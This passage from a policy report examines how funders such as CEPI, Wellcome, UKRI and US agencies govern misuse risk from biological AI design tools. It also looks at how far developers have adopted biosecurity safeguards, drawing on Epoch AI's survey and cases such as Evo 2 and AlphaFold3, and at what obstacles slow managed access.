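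CEPI wants clear, objective access criteria, set in advance. In March 2026, it discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's Africa office. Participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user to depend on context and to be overseen by representative, transparent bodies. These aims can conflict, because a fixed list of credentials allows quick decisions during an outbreak but could exclude capable laboratories. CEPI could reduce this problem by reviewing unusual applicants before an outbreak, when there is time to consider each case.

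### Wellcome's general duties

Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* applies to all research the charity funds. It expressly covers computational and AI work that could pose a biosafety, biosecurity or misuse risk, even if the project involves no laboratory work.

The university or company receiving the money must show that it has considered how to ensure responsible use of technologies such as AI biodesign tools. It must also have a person or committee responsible for biological risk throughout the project. The researchers must describe the risks in their application, assess them before starting work, look out for new ones and seek independent expert advice.

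These duties are broad, and Wellcome leaves the details to the people it funds. It doesn't ask for a score, name a test for AI models or say when a developer should restrict access. How thorough the assessment is therefore depends on the team, which could use NTI's risk levels or just write a paragraph about responsible use.

Wellcome also tells researchers to consider safer alternatives to risky experiments, such as computer models. This is good advice for preventing laboratory accidents, but it can mislead a team whose model is itself the possible hazard. An accurate prediction tool may give other people a capability they didn't have, even if it replaces a risky experiment.

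The charity will pay for biosafety and biosecurity training and related travel. It will also pay for staff to manage biological risks if an institution has no established provision for this. It doesn't list model testing or the cost of running an API among these expenses.

### UKRI and unrestricted access

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together Britain's seven public research councils and two other funding bodies. The councils for biology and medicine published their first statement on research misuse in 2015 and later revised it to reflect developments such as AI. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated on June 2, 2026, applies to everything UKRI funds, wherever the work takes place.

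The statement gives examples of research with potential misuse risk. Several involve AI, including computationally redesigning traits that help a pathogen cause disease, and using AI to design experiments without human intervention. Another is "unrestricted access to predictive, computational and synthesis technologies" that may enable risky research. This is the most important line in the document for tool developers, because it identifies the way a team shares a model as a possible risk, even if the team's own experiments are safe.

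UKRI doesn't ban open release, but applicants must weigh benefits against risks, consider safer approaches and plan safeguards in proportion to the danger. UKRI may seek expert advice, require a formal risk assessment before work starts, or make funding conditional on approval by a local safety committee or similar body. It can also add special conditions to the award, including a right to follow up on how researchers manage the risks during the project.

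In UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, the councils announced a new application question that would begin in early 2026. According to UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, applicants must explain how someone could misuse their research and what they are doing about it. They should consider tools and technologies as well as the intended outputs. The example is about curing a disease or dealing with a pathogen or toxin, and applicants can mark the question as not relevant. A computer scientist who builds protein models might mark it that way without realizing that the policy statement covers AI tools.

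UKRI also gives developers less help than CEPI does. UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* lists only British advice on DNA screening and a World Health Organization framework for the life sciences as outside guidance. Neither is specifically about rating or restricting an AI model. UKRI could add the Global Risk Index and NTI's papers to that list with almost no effort.

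### What US federal funders require

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, the National Institutes of Health stopped accepting applications for such research and withdrew its notice implementing the government's 2024 dual-use policy.

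The White House then missed its deadline for a replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the subject, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July.

The policy largely exempts AI developers. Purely computational research, including building models or using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern." Entities of concern are foreign countries, institutions and people that the government considers a risk. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed agent and that work would meet the definition of dangerous research. Federal money can therefore pay for a model that designs new forms of a virus, but not for making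 a more dangerous virus from one of its designs.

Computational research that is not prohibited may still be covered by funding rules. The U.S. Government requires applicants for federal life sciences funding to state in writing whether their work is dangerous gain-of-function research. Its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a computational team would probably have to make this statement too. But the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research refers to research "with a biological agent," so a team that never handles one could answer no without having rated or tested its model.

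The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose this over a ban on funding for biological research that uses AI.

The agencies' own rules have not filled the gap so far. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised detailed guidance within 120 days, or by November 17, but there was no public sign of it by early December. A separate draft biosafety policy that NIH (2026) published in August would apply to research "in laboratory settings" involving known or potential biohazards, which leaves out purely computational projects.

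The National Science Foundation (NSF) is also rewriting its grant rules. The draft replaces the section on dual-use research with one on dangerous gain-of-function research and explicitly excludes computational work, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. Public comment closed on August 24.

No NIH or NSF rule now in force appears to require grantees to assess a biological AI tool for misuse, test it before release, or limit who can use it for biosecurity reasons, so grantees who do these things are probably doing them voluntarily.

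### One vaccine project, three funders

Suppose a British university team wants to design proteins for vaccines against a family of respiratory viruses. It will train a model on public sequences and on new measurements of which changes help a virus escape antibodies. The team will make these measurements with pseudoviruses, which can enter cells but can't spread from one to the next. A partner laboratory will test the designs as isolated proteins, and the team plans to post the model's weights for anyone to download.

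| | CEPI | Wellcome | UKRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team must declare | Scored risks, safeguards, laboratory work and release plans | Risks and the safer methods it considered | Possible misuse and planned safeguards |
| What it must test | Nothing automatically, but CEPI can require an outside evaluation | No model test specified, but it must assess the project's risks | No model test specified, but it must assess the project's risks |
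| What it must restrict | It must justify open release, and CEPI can require managed access | Nothing specified | Nothing specified, but UKRI can add conditions |
| What it must report later | Changes in the assessed risk | Significant changes in risk, incidents and near misses | Significant changes, including new or greater misuse risks |

The team's application to Wellcome is fairly easy because it can point to its use of pseudoviruses, which Wellcome gives as an example of a safer method. UKRI recommends them too. Pseudoviruses make an accident less likely, but the resulting data is no less informative. A model trained on that data could learn a great deal about immune evasion, and anyone who downloaded the weights could use what it had learned. The team should discuss this in its risk assessment, though neither funder's example would prompt it to.

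UKRI's statement gives the team more reason to consider how to release the model's weights, since unrestricted access is one of its examples. The team might propose an API for general use and downloadable weights for vaccine researchers. If the team insisted on open release, UKRI could ask an expert whether the benefits justified it. The result would depend heavily on whether one of the reviewers understood AI models.

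CEPI's form is the hardest to complete without addressing the issue. Suppose the team scores itself 3 for increasing an expert's ability to cause harm, 2 for lowering barriers to non-experts, 1 for autonomy, 2 for the balance of benefits and risks, and 5 for the laboratory tests. If the team averages these scores, it gets 2.6.

Now suppose the team replaces open release with managed access, which lowers the score for expert misuse from 3 to 2 and the average to 2.4. If the team instead keeps open release but drops the laboratory tests, the average falls to 1.8. By this measure, canceling a harmless test of isolated proteins looks four times as useful as controlling access to the model. CEPI's reviewers would presumably notice the problem, and they don't have to use an average. They would do better to judge the laboratory work separately and base the access decision on what the model can do.

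CEPI could then ask outside experts to evaluate the model, and require managed access if the experts were worried. Wellcome and UKRI could negotiate the same result, but only CEPI tells applicants in advance that this may happen.

### Enforcement and self-assessment

All three funders depend on applicants to recognize the risk in their own work. Wanting a grant gives a team one reason to rate its model as harmless, and hoping to release the model openly gives it another.

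UKRI tries to encourage applicants to declare misuse risks by promising that doing so won't prejudice the funding decision. It also tells reviewers to raise concerns that applicants have missed. Wellcome requires independent advice but suggests local biosafety committees as a source, which usually know much more about laboratory containment than about model weights. CEPI's review by its own biosecurity staff is the strongest of these checks, especially when CEPI brings in outside experts.

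Under the new American policy, when researchers state that their work isn't potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, an independent body may audit up to 25% of those statements each year. Someone who deliberately makes a false statement could lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. CEPI and UKRI could borrow this idea and audit a much smaller sample of AI projects that applicants had described as low-risk. Auditing even 20 projects a year would give them some idea of how often applicants miss a serious problem.

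A bigger weakness is that a team often releases its model near the end of a project, when the funder has already paid most of the grant. Ending the award at that point costs the team little and doesn't undo the release. CEPI expects regular updates to a project's risk register and to a joint monitoring group, which gives its staff a chance to learn about a planned release before it happens. UKRI can reserve a right to follow up, but it describes that right as lasting for the project's lifetime, and a team might post the weights a month after the project ends.

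A better condition would require grantees to get the funder's approval before releasing the weights, even after the grant ends. The funder could also hold back the last payment until it has approved a release plan. Both would be easier to enforce than a general promise to act responsibly, because anyone can check whether the weights are online.

### Conflict with open-data rules

Research funders have long urged scientists to share their work, so a developer who restricts a model or dataset for security reasons may seem to be breaking the grant's conditions on sharing. UKRI addresses this conflict more clearly than the other funders. Researchers must consider national and biological security before sharing anything from a project with misuse risk, and should otherwise follow UKRI's open research policies. The vaccine team could therefore publish its methods and results but limit access to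 the weights, if it could explain why.

The same statement allows UKRI to demand faster sharing of publishable findings in a public health emergency. This could be difficult for the team, because during an outbreak its measurements of immune evasion would be most useful to vaccine developers, but it would also have the least time to check who was asking for them.

The pressure toward openness may increase in the United States. NSF's draft rule would require researchers to deposit the datasets behind a paper in its public repository when the paper comes out, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. If the vaccine team had an NSF-funded partner, that partner might have to publish measurements that the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would keep in a secure environment. NSF could avoid this with an exception for pathogen data that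 would give a model dangerous capabilities. Without one, researchers would have to choose between meeting a condition of their funding and following the Biosecurity Data Levels, which nobody enforces.

### Work these funders don't pay for

NTI found that private funders, including philanthropies and investors, often have few or no biosecurity safeguards, even though they pay for a growing share of biological research. A company that trains a protein model with investors' money doesn't have to fill in CEPI's form or answer UKRI's question.

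The American policy also reaches some research that the federal government doesn't fund. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must report potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that they do with other money. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and may find it harder to get federal money later if they don't. The reporting requirement concerns experiments with biological agents, so it does little about AI models.

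CEPI could apply the same approach to AI. Its self-assessment already covers awardees who use AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences, even if someone else built the tools. CEPI could ask whether a tool's developer had assessed it for misuse, and prefer tools whose developers had. Developers who wanted CEPI's awardees as customers would then have a reason to assess their tools for misuse.

Such pressure won't affect a developer who doesn't want CEPI's money or customers. A team can also train a model with private funds, post the weights, and then apply for a grant to use it in vaccine research. CEPI could refuse to fund the new project, but anyone could already download the model.

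## Have developers adopted the guidance?

Few developers of biological AI tools have documented any of the measures the guidance recommends. In the largest survey of the field, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of models, and more than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. Some well-known biological AI tools have safeguards like the recommended ones, but in most cases their developers acted before the detailed guidance came out or worked directly with biosecurity specialists.

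### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI set out to list biology models released since September 2024, including obscure ones. Its researchers searched two academic databases and a chemistry preprint server and found about 34,000 candidate papers. They used a language model to filter out papers that didn't introduce a relevant model, first based on titles and abstracts, then on full texts. They used another language model to extract details from the remaining papers, such as each model's training data, how people could access it, and what its developers had done to address misuse.

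The final database has 1,196 models. Researchers annotated 72 notable ones by hand, mostly models that had prominent developers, popular code or many citations, or that appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. For the other 1,124, they relied on the language model's annotations but checked every entry that listed a safeguard. The safeguards in the database are therefore probably real, but the language model may have missed others, because the researchers didn't check every entry without one.

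Epoch AI told the language model to count removing dangerous viruses from the training data as a safeguard. It told the language model not to count a developer's statement that someone could misuse its model, or that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. This is a sensible way to measure adoption, because the guidance asks developers to do something about the risks as well as mention them.

In the table, the percentages are Epoch AI's and the numbers of models are calculations from them.

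| Documented practice | All models | Frontier language models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 3.2% (about 38) | 95% (about 21) | 1.4% (about 17) |
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% (about 30) | About 18 | About 12 |
| Test for risky capabilities before release | 2.3% (about 28) | About 19 | About 9 |

About 38 of the database's 1,196 models (3.2%) have safeguards. Among those that aren't frontier language models, Epoch AI reports that 65% use safety techniques applied after training, 35% filter their training data, and 6% filter requests or outputs during use. These percentages fit 11, 6 and 1 models out of 17, since a model can have several safeguards. Subtracting 17 from the 38 leaves 21 frontier language models with safeguards. If 21 is 95% of the frontier language models, the database has about 22 of them and 1,174 other models, and 17 is indeed 1.4% of 1,174.

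Epoch AI reports that frontier language models make up 60% of the models with risk assessments and 68% of those with tests (the second and third rows). Among the other models, about one in 70 has a documented safeguard, one in 100 has a risk assessment, and one in 130 has been through a documented test.

Some of the 17 models may not be biological AI tools in the usual sense. The database includes AI agents for biology research, some of which are built on an existing frontier language model. Developers of those agents can add instructions to refuse dangerous requests much more easily than the developer of a protein model can. This might explain why 11 of the 17 models use safety techniques applied after training, which include refusals and screening of users' requests. Only 6 filter their training data, as the developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 did.

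Restricted access is also rare. Only about 45 models (3.8%) are available solely through an API. Many of those are probably frontier language models, which companies usually offer this way, so even fewer biological AI tools probably have the kind of access NTI recommends for riskier models. Developers share the training code for 28% of models. The survey's 23% figure for open weights is probably too low, because the survey's language model recorded weights as open only when a paper explicitly mentioned their release.

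### Has adoption increased?

An earlier count doesn't show whether developers have adopted the guidance. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported for Epoch AI that fewer than 3% of about 360 models had safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 3% of 375 tools, probably from the same dataset. Adoption would appear to have risen slightly if this is compared with the later 3.2%, but to have fallen by half if it is compared with 1.4%.

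Neither conclusion is justified, because the two counts cover different kinds of models. Villalobos and Atanasov prioritized recent models that were especially capable, large or scientifically important, while the 2026 survey was also designed to find little-known ones. Villalobos and Atanasov also counted risk evaluations as safeguards, whereas the 2026 survey reports them separately. Epoch AI has published its search terms and its instructions to the language model, so someone could measure a trend by repeating the 2026 method on newer papers.

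In both counts, the best-known tools appear more likely to have safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov noticed this among the most capable models, including AlphaFold3 and ESM3. In the 2026 survey, 25 of the 72 notable models (35%) had safeguards. If all the frontier language models count as notable, about 4 of the other 50 notable models (8%) had safeguards, compared with about 1% of the remaining 1,124 models. With so few models, one or two could change the 8% considerably.

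The 2026 survey also came too early to show how developers responded to the newest guidance. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, it appeared on February 20, only weeks after NTI released its access framework. A team whose paper was already in the database couldn't have read the framework before deciding how to release its model. The survey is most useful as a baseline for measuring later adoption.

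### Resemblance, citation and cause

A developer can do what the guidance recommends without having read it. To judge whether the guidance has had any influence, it helps to separate three things:

- **Resemblance:** The developer does something the guidance recommends.
- **Citation:** The developer refers to the guidance in a paper, a model card (the document that describes a released model) or another public statement.
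- **Cause:** The developer acts because of the guidance and would otherwise have done something different.

Epoch AI's figures measure only whether developers' practices resemble the guidance, which can happen for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. Carter and Butchello describe a small foundation that shares biological datasets for training AI models. People must request access by email, then use a password and an assigned key. The main purpose of these controls is to give the scientists who contributed data time to publish or apply for patents, although they resemble managed access. The foundation separately removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins.

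A US national laboratory in the same set of case studies restricts access partly for security. It has published some of its datasets and tools in full, but plans to share its generative design systems only with vetted collaborators. Anyone who wants to use the systems connected to laboratory experiments must visit in person and work under supervision. The laboratory consulted biosecurity experts about these arrangements, but had no established method for assessing the risks. Carter and Butchello drew on such cases to write their framework, so the practice influenced the guidance.

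The order of events rules out some other claims about cause:

| Date | Guidance or pledge | Release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | NTI's first report on AI and biology | |
| March 2024 | Community commitments | |
| May 2024 | | AlphaFold3, through a web server |
| June 2024 | | ESM3 |
| November 2024 | NTI's paper on safeguards | AlphaFold3's weights, for noncommercial users |
| February 2025 | | Evo 2 |
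| September 2025 | Global Risk Index | |
| October 2025 | | Microsoft and IBBIS's restricted data and code |
| January 2026 | NTI's access framework | |

All of these releases came before the access framework. AlphaFold3's web server and ESM3 also came before NTI's detailed advice on safeguards. Their developers could have read the more general advice in the 2023 report, but there is no clear evidence that it changed their plans.

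### AlphaFold3 and ESM3

Google DeepMind's precautions for AlphaFold3 closely resemble the guidance. The AlphaFold3 web server doesn't make predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about another biological model. DeepMind also consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry. It says this built on its consultations for AlphaFold2, in a statement quoted in the *biosecurity statements repository*. DeepMind was therefore asking outsiders about risk before most of the guidance existed.

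Biosecurity specialists may well have influenced DeepMind through these conversations, but that wouldn't show that publishing guidance works, because few developers can consult 50 experts.

DeepMind later released AlphaFold3's weights to noncommercial users, which brought access to the model closer to NTI's tiers. But the release made the model more open, and researchers who wanted fewer restrictions had pushed for it.

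In addition to offering two levels of access to ESM3, EvolutionaryScale filtered viral sequences and data on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins out of the training data for the smaller, open version. Some of the company's researchers have signed the community commitments, which came out three months before ESM3. The commitments may have influenced how the company released the model. They are less likely to have prompted the filtering, because EvolutionaryScale had to choose the training data before it trained the model.

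The company also had a commercial reason to keep its best model behind an API. Carter and Butchello note that companies' decisions about access often combine commercial interests with concerns about misuse. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell how much each reason mattered.

### Evo 2

The evidence that biosecurity researchers influenced the model is stronger for Evo 2, because some of them helped develop it. Their involvement began with the first Evo. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes an ethics and safety investigation by Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford and two colleagues. All three later helped write *AI and biosecurity*, the 2024 article that called for national rules on advanced biological models.

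Hernandez-Boussard and one of those colleagues also helped write *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the *Nature* paper that presents the model. So did Jassi Pannu, who worked on leaving viruses out of the training data. She has also written some of the guidance, including *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025, with Bloomfield and colleagues), which NTI's framework cites. The Evo 2 team got advice directly from these researchers while building the model, instead of having to rely on reports.

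The team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data and tested the model on those viruses. NTI and other organizations have recommended both kinds of precaution.

However, Arc departed sharply from NTI's advice on access when it released the whole Evo 2 model openly in February 2025. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub, and its training data more than 48,000 times, by the time the *Nature* paper came out in March 2026. Under NTI's framework, a general model trained on diverse genomes would be at least Level 2, so people would have to identify themselves before downloading the weights. Laboratory tests have since confirmed that some Evo 2 designs work, which NTI considers a reason for a higher rating.

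NTI published the framework almost a year after Arc Institute released Evo 2, so the release isn't evidence that Arc ignored it. Arc presents Evo 2 as an example of what open science can achieve, but also says that future versions will need more safety work as they become more capable. How Arc releases the next version will be better evidence of whether NTI's advice on access has persuaded it.

Epoch AI's survey correctly classifies Evo 2 as a model with a risk assessment, tests and safeguards. However, Arc followed only part of what biosecurity organizations now recommend, which the classification doesn't show.

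### The restricted release by Microsoft and IBBIS

Microsoft and its partners studied whether software that screens DNA orders could recognize harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. IBBIS now gives approved researchers access to the study's sensitive data and code, with conditions that depend on the hazard.

Biosecurity specialists influenced this decision. Before publishing, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything released so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted more withheld. Microsoft designed the tiers in response to this disagreement. It also borrowed a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers often keep a newly discovered weakness secret until a fix is ready.

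But the specialists gave this advice directly, before NTI had published its framework. The project may also have influenced NTI. One of Carter and Butchello's case studies concerns an unnamed international organization with data and a tool from a study of DNA screening, which closely matches IBBIS's situation. The organization was considering tiers of access based on a user's identity, affiliation and purpose, and NTI's suggested checks include all three.

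Microsoft hopes other researchers will use the arrangement as a template. It shows that a developer, a nonprofit and a journal can agree on restricted access, but it is weak evidence about biodesign tools in general. The study was meant to expose a security weakness, so the case for restricting its data was stronger than it is for most biodesign tools, which developers build to help with ordinary research.

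### Has guidance caused anything by itself?

The metadata standard is the clearest case. It began as one of NTI's recommended pilot projects and probably wouldn't exist without that recommendation. When the white paper came out in 2025, NTI was still planning to look for tool developers and DNA manufacturers to test the standard and help spread it. The guidance had therefore led NTI to build the standard, but this doesn't show that other developers had adopted it.

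Grant terms could provide clearer evidence of adoption. If a CEPI awardee's contract required it to restrict a tool and it did so, the reason would be fairly obvious, though the developer would be responding to the funding as well as the guidance.

The most convincing evidence of voluntary adoption would be a developer who had planned an open release, read the guidance, and then chose a different kind of release. Few teams publish abandoned plans, so such cases could exist without outsiders knowing. NTI could ask developers about this in interviews and publish the answers without naming the tools.

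### Who cites the guidance?

The Institute for Protein Design, a leading developer of protein design tools, describes the community commitments and the scientists who signed them on its website. But the institute hosted the summit that led to the commitments. A citation from a laboratory that had no part in writing them would be better evidence that they had spread.

There is no well-known example of a developer adopting NTI's four risk levels. Arc Institute's March 2026 account of Evo 2 describes its safety work without mentioning NTI, the Global Risk Index or the community commitments. A thorough search of release papers and model cards from 2026 might still find developers who cite any of these. Epoch AI's database can't show whether developers have adopted the guidance because it has no field for the guidance a developer used.

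Developers cite one another's safeguards. The *Protein Set Transformer* paper, which describes a model trained on viral genomes, discusses AlphaFold3's restricted server and the data that the developers of Evo and ESM3 left out of training. It then gives reasons for considering its own model low-risk, including that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Whether this meets Epoch AI's requirement for a formal risk assessment is debatable, but it is more than most developers have published, and other scientists can examine the reasoning.

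This suggests that safeguards may spread when one research team copies another. Shiying He and PT Nhean released a first draft of the *biosecurity statements repository* in October 2025 to encourage such copying. The idea for the repository came from a post by biosecurity researchers Langenkamp and Alexanian (2025), *Five Tractable Biosecurity Projects You Could Start Tomorrow*. They thought many developers of biological tools cared about misuse but didn't know "what to do," and that examples from other teams could help establish norms.

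The repository has roughly 10 to 20 examples. For each one, He and Nhean record how people can use the tool, whether they have to pay, and what its developers did about biosecurity, such as consulting experts, filtering data, testing for dual-use risk and publishing the results. They also quote the developers, so a small team can see how others have explained similar decisions and adapt the language for its own paper.

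The *biosecurity statements repository* can't show how common these practices are, because He and Nhean looked for developers who had made public statements. Its category for developers who adopt a governance framework is close to what a study of the guidance's influence would need, but it also includes developers who write their own framework. Splitting the category in two, and naming the outside documents that developers followed, would make the repository much more useful for measuring adoption.

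### What the low figures leave out

Epoch AI could find a safeguard only if the developers documented it. For most models, the language model read only the paper, but developers might describe their precautions on a website or in a separate document, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaFold3. A team that adapts a model trained on filtered data may also inherit some protection without mentioning it.

Access restrictions are especially easy to miss. Epoch AI includes them in its definition of safeguards, but its instructions to the language model list only data filtering, tests, risk assessments and safety techniques applied after training. A small laboratory that checked every user before sharing its model's weights might therefore appear to have no safeguards. Since managed access is central to NTI's advice, future surveys should record it separately and note whether access was restricted for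 security or business reasons.

Epoch AI has little information about the models that biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use, so its data mostly omit them. These companies often guard their models closely, so including them would probably raise the share with restricted access. The higher share would be weak evidence that biosecurity guidance had influenced developers, because these companies already had valuable secrets to protect.

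Many tools also don't need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tools that help people design or engineer biology from those used for tasks such as harmless classification or quality control. Nobody should expect the developer of a quality-control model to filter its training data for pathogens. Even if every developer followed the guidance, therefore, most of the models in Epoch AI's database would still not have safeguards.

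A better measure would be the share of higher-risk tools that have safeguards. The Global Risk Index rated about 1% of the tools in its search Red. Excluding frontier language models, about 1.4% of the models in Epoch AI's survey have safeguards. These percentages come from different sets of tools, and there is no evidence that the safeguards are on the tools rated Red, so their similarity does not show that the riskiest tools are protected.

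The available evidence suggests that many developers have not adopted the guidance. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could use them without the access checks NTI now recommends for riskier tools. In Epoch AI's database, 38 models were trained on sequences from GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Only 17 models in the database have safeguards on record, so at least 21 of the 38 have none on record, and very likely more. Some of these models may be harmless, but their developers should at least explain how they judged the risk.

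Outsiders can't match the two lists because CLTR and RAND withhold the names of the tools they rated and Epoch AI removes the safeguard details from its public database. The three organizations could compare their records privately and publish only the totals, which would show how many Red tools have any safeguard without revealing which have none.

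## What keeps developers from adopting it, and what could change that?

A developer who manages access has to pay for hosting, vet users, write a license and find a journal that will accept a paper about a tool readers can't freely download. The most detailed evidence on these obstacles is in the appendices to NTI's access framework, for which Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organizations that had restricted a resource or were considering it. The remedies they propose depend mostly on funders, journals and hosting platforms, few of which have acted.

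### What the six organizations reported

| Organization | What it holds | What made managed access difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Small international organization | A tool and datasets from a study of DNA screening | Staff time, checks on each user, and legal fees for data agreements and export controls |
| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI tools | Legal and hosting fees, contributors with differing terms, and worries about liability |
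| US national laboratory | Datasets, design systems and automated experiments for biodefense | Scientists' strong preference for openness |
| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases and models | Governance across many countries, restricted types of data, and export controls |
| Funder that also develops models | Databases, tools and large general models of biology | Little guidance on rating risks or choosing safeguards to match |
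| US national laboratory | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | Few journals that would publish results from a closed model |

Money was mainly a problem for the small organizations. The two national laboratories already had computers, lawyers and procedures for vetting collaborators, and neither reported much difficulty paying for managed access. The foundation, by contrast, spent considerable time and legal fees on its license because the scientists who contributed data wanted different terms. Nearly all of the six organizations also used outside databases or tools, each with its own conditions of use.

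Staff turnover is a particular problem for universities. Carter and Butchello think even the simple registration they suggest for Level 2 tools could be hard to keep up where resources are short or people leave often. If a doctoral student sets up the system and then graduates, someone else has to answer the requests, probably for a tool that no longer has a grant.

Most of the organizations believed their resources carried some risk, but they often had to judge it case by case with little guidance. Pannu similarly told Axios in February 2026 that, without expert-backed guidance, some developers were making "their best guess" about which viral data to leave out of training. She took part in NTI's project, so her comment isn't fully independent support.

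Openness rules are another obstacle to adoption. Most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available, and several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. A team that restricts its model therefore has fewer places to publish, and may not know whether a journal will accept the restrictions until the work is finished.

Distrust is harder to fix with money. Moving a platform from a US national laboratory to an international nonprofit might reassure foreign scientists who are wary of the US government. It would do less for scientists who fear revealing their research interests, because the nonprofit would still hold a list of names and projects that a government could demand.

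### How much can six interviews show?

None of the six organizations is a university laboratory, although universities built most of the models in Epoch AI's survey. Only eight of the 30 named participants in the wider project work at universities, and one of them is the head of communications at the Institute for Protein Design. The six organizations can explain what slows down a willing developer, but not why other developers never consider managed access.

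No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover these questions with a broad sample of developers. Most of the other evidence, such as the informal interviews behind Rivera's 2025 paper, also comes from small groups of people already involved in the debate.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees, is the closest thing to outside testimony. It praises NTI's framework but says the framework overlooks academic incentives. Committees took years to accept open-source software as a real contribution, and the writer expects most of them not to give similar credit for a managed release, which also has maintenance costs. This is one person's experience, but the six organizations had less reason to notice the obstacle because none of them is a university department that decides promotions.

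Other developers object on principle because they think restrictions do more harm than good, and free servers won't persuade them. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), a summary of a *Nature* feature, describes experts' concern that poorly designed safeguards would hold back science, particularly for researchers in under-resourced places who depend on open-source software.

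Surveying developers would be fairly cheap, because Epoch AI has already identified more than 1,100 models and the papers describing them usually give an author's contact address. Researchers could ask these developers whether they had seen any of the guidance, whether they had considered restricting access, and what led to their decision. The answers would show whether to spend money first on hosting, publicity or changing what universities reward.

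### Free computing for developers who manage access

Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow appropriate access procedures. This would remove one disadvantage of an API, the cost of running it.

Developers would also have to pay for staff time, in addition to computing. A laboratory with about 3,000 API users, as many as AlphaGenome attracted, would need 500 hours to check their affiliations at ten minutes each, or roughly three months of one employee's full-time work. Most academic tools would attract far fewer users, but somebody would still have to do the checks, so a subsidy should cover staff as well as servers. Feldman and colleagues would instead shift much of this work to the users' own institutions.

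*BioFirewall* (2026) describes working code for three of the safeguards NTI recommends: screening, signed design records and tiered access. A laboratory could adapt such code instead of writing its own, but it would still need to find an organization to verify people's credentials, because the access system only has a place to plug in that check.

No funder appears to offer computing on the terms NTI suggests. The closest is CEPI, which may pay for safeguards on projects it funds. Large amounts of computing are available for related purposes. The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, has £100 million in public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in computing and model credits (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The lab will use this support to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments.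 The announcement includes no offer of credits to outside developers in return for managing access, but the lab's partners could add one for a small share of the total.

### Shared hosting platforms

A shared platform would spread the costs across many tools. It could verify users, monitor requests, handle cybersecurity and provide licenses, so a small laboratory wouldn't need to do all this itself. It could also give reviewers the full model when they needed it.

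Carter and Butchello describe two versions. One would serve an existing community, such as one funder's grantees, and would suit higher-risk tools because its operator would already know many of the users and their projects. The other would be an independent site for lower-risk tools, where scientists could compare similar models, see which worked best for a task and follow tutorials.

Many interviewees thought a platform's main attraction would be an easy way to run models through an API. That seems right, because it would give developers and users a reason to join even if they cared little about biosecurity. A platform could also show developers how many people use their tools. An academic could put those numbers in a promotion file, which might partly answer the objection from Virginia.

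Interviewees expected such a platform to be expensive to build and maintain, but Carter and Butchello don't estimate the cost. Besides providing computing, the operator would have to develop APIs, update the software and support users for as long as scientists relied on the tools. A three-year grant could leave developers without support when it ended.

Parts of this already exist. Developers can set up a model page on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to require registration and acceptance of a license. This is an easy first step for a Level 2 tool, although clicking "accept" doesn't prove where somebody works. An interviewee for NTI's horizon scan noted that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or APIs while keeping the weights private.

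Biohub, a research organization backed by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, runs a platform that grew out of a collection of models chosen for scientific relevance and ease of use, as its *Introducing early access to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's platform* explains. Users who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences must apply through Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, and a review can take up to 30 days. Other users avoid this paperwork, but a month is a long time during an outbreak, and an impatient scientist may switch to an open model.

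CEPI has begun developing its vaccine platform, and NTI plans a platform to demonstrate managed access. In September, however, NTI still described the framework as "proposed."

### Standard licenses and training

Several of the six organizations wanted standard licenses, and Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for templates suited to each risk level. A single text wouldn't work, because the foundation's contributors needed different terms. A better template would standardize the security clauses, such as the ban on passing a Level 3 model to others, and offer options for patents, authorship and the length of any embargo. Lawyers would still have to check export controls, but they wouldn't have to draft the whole license.

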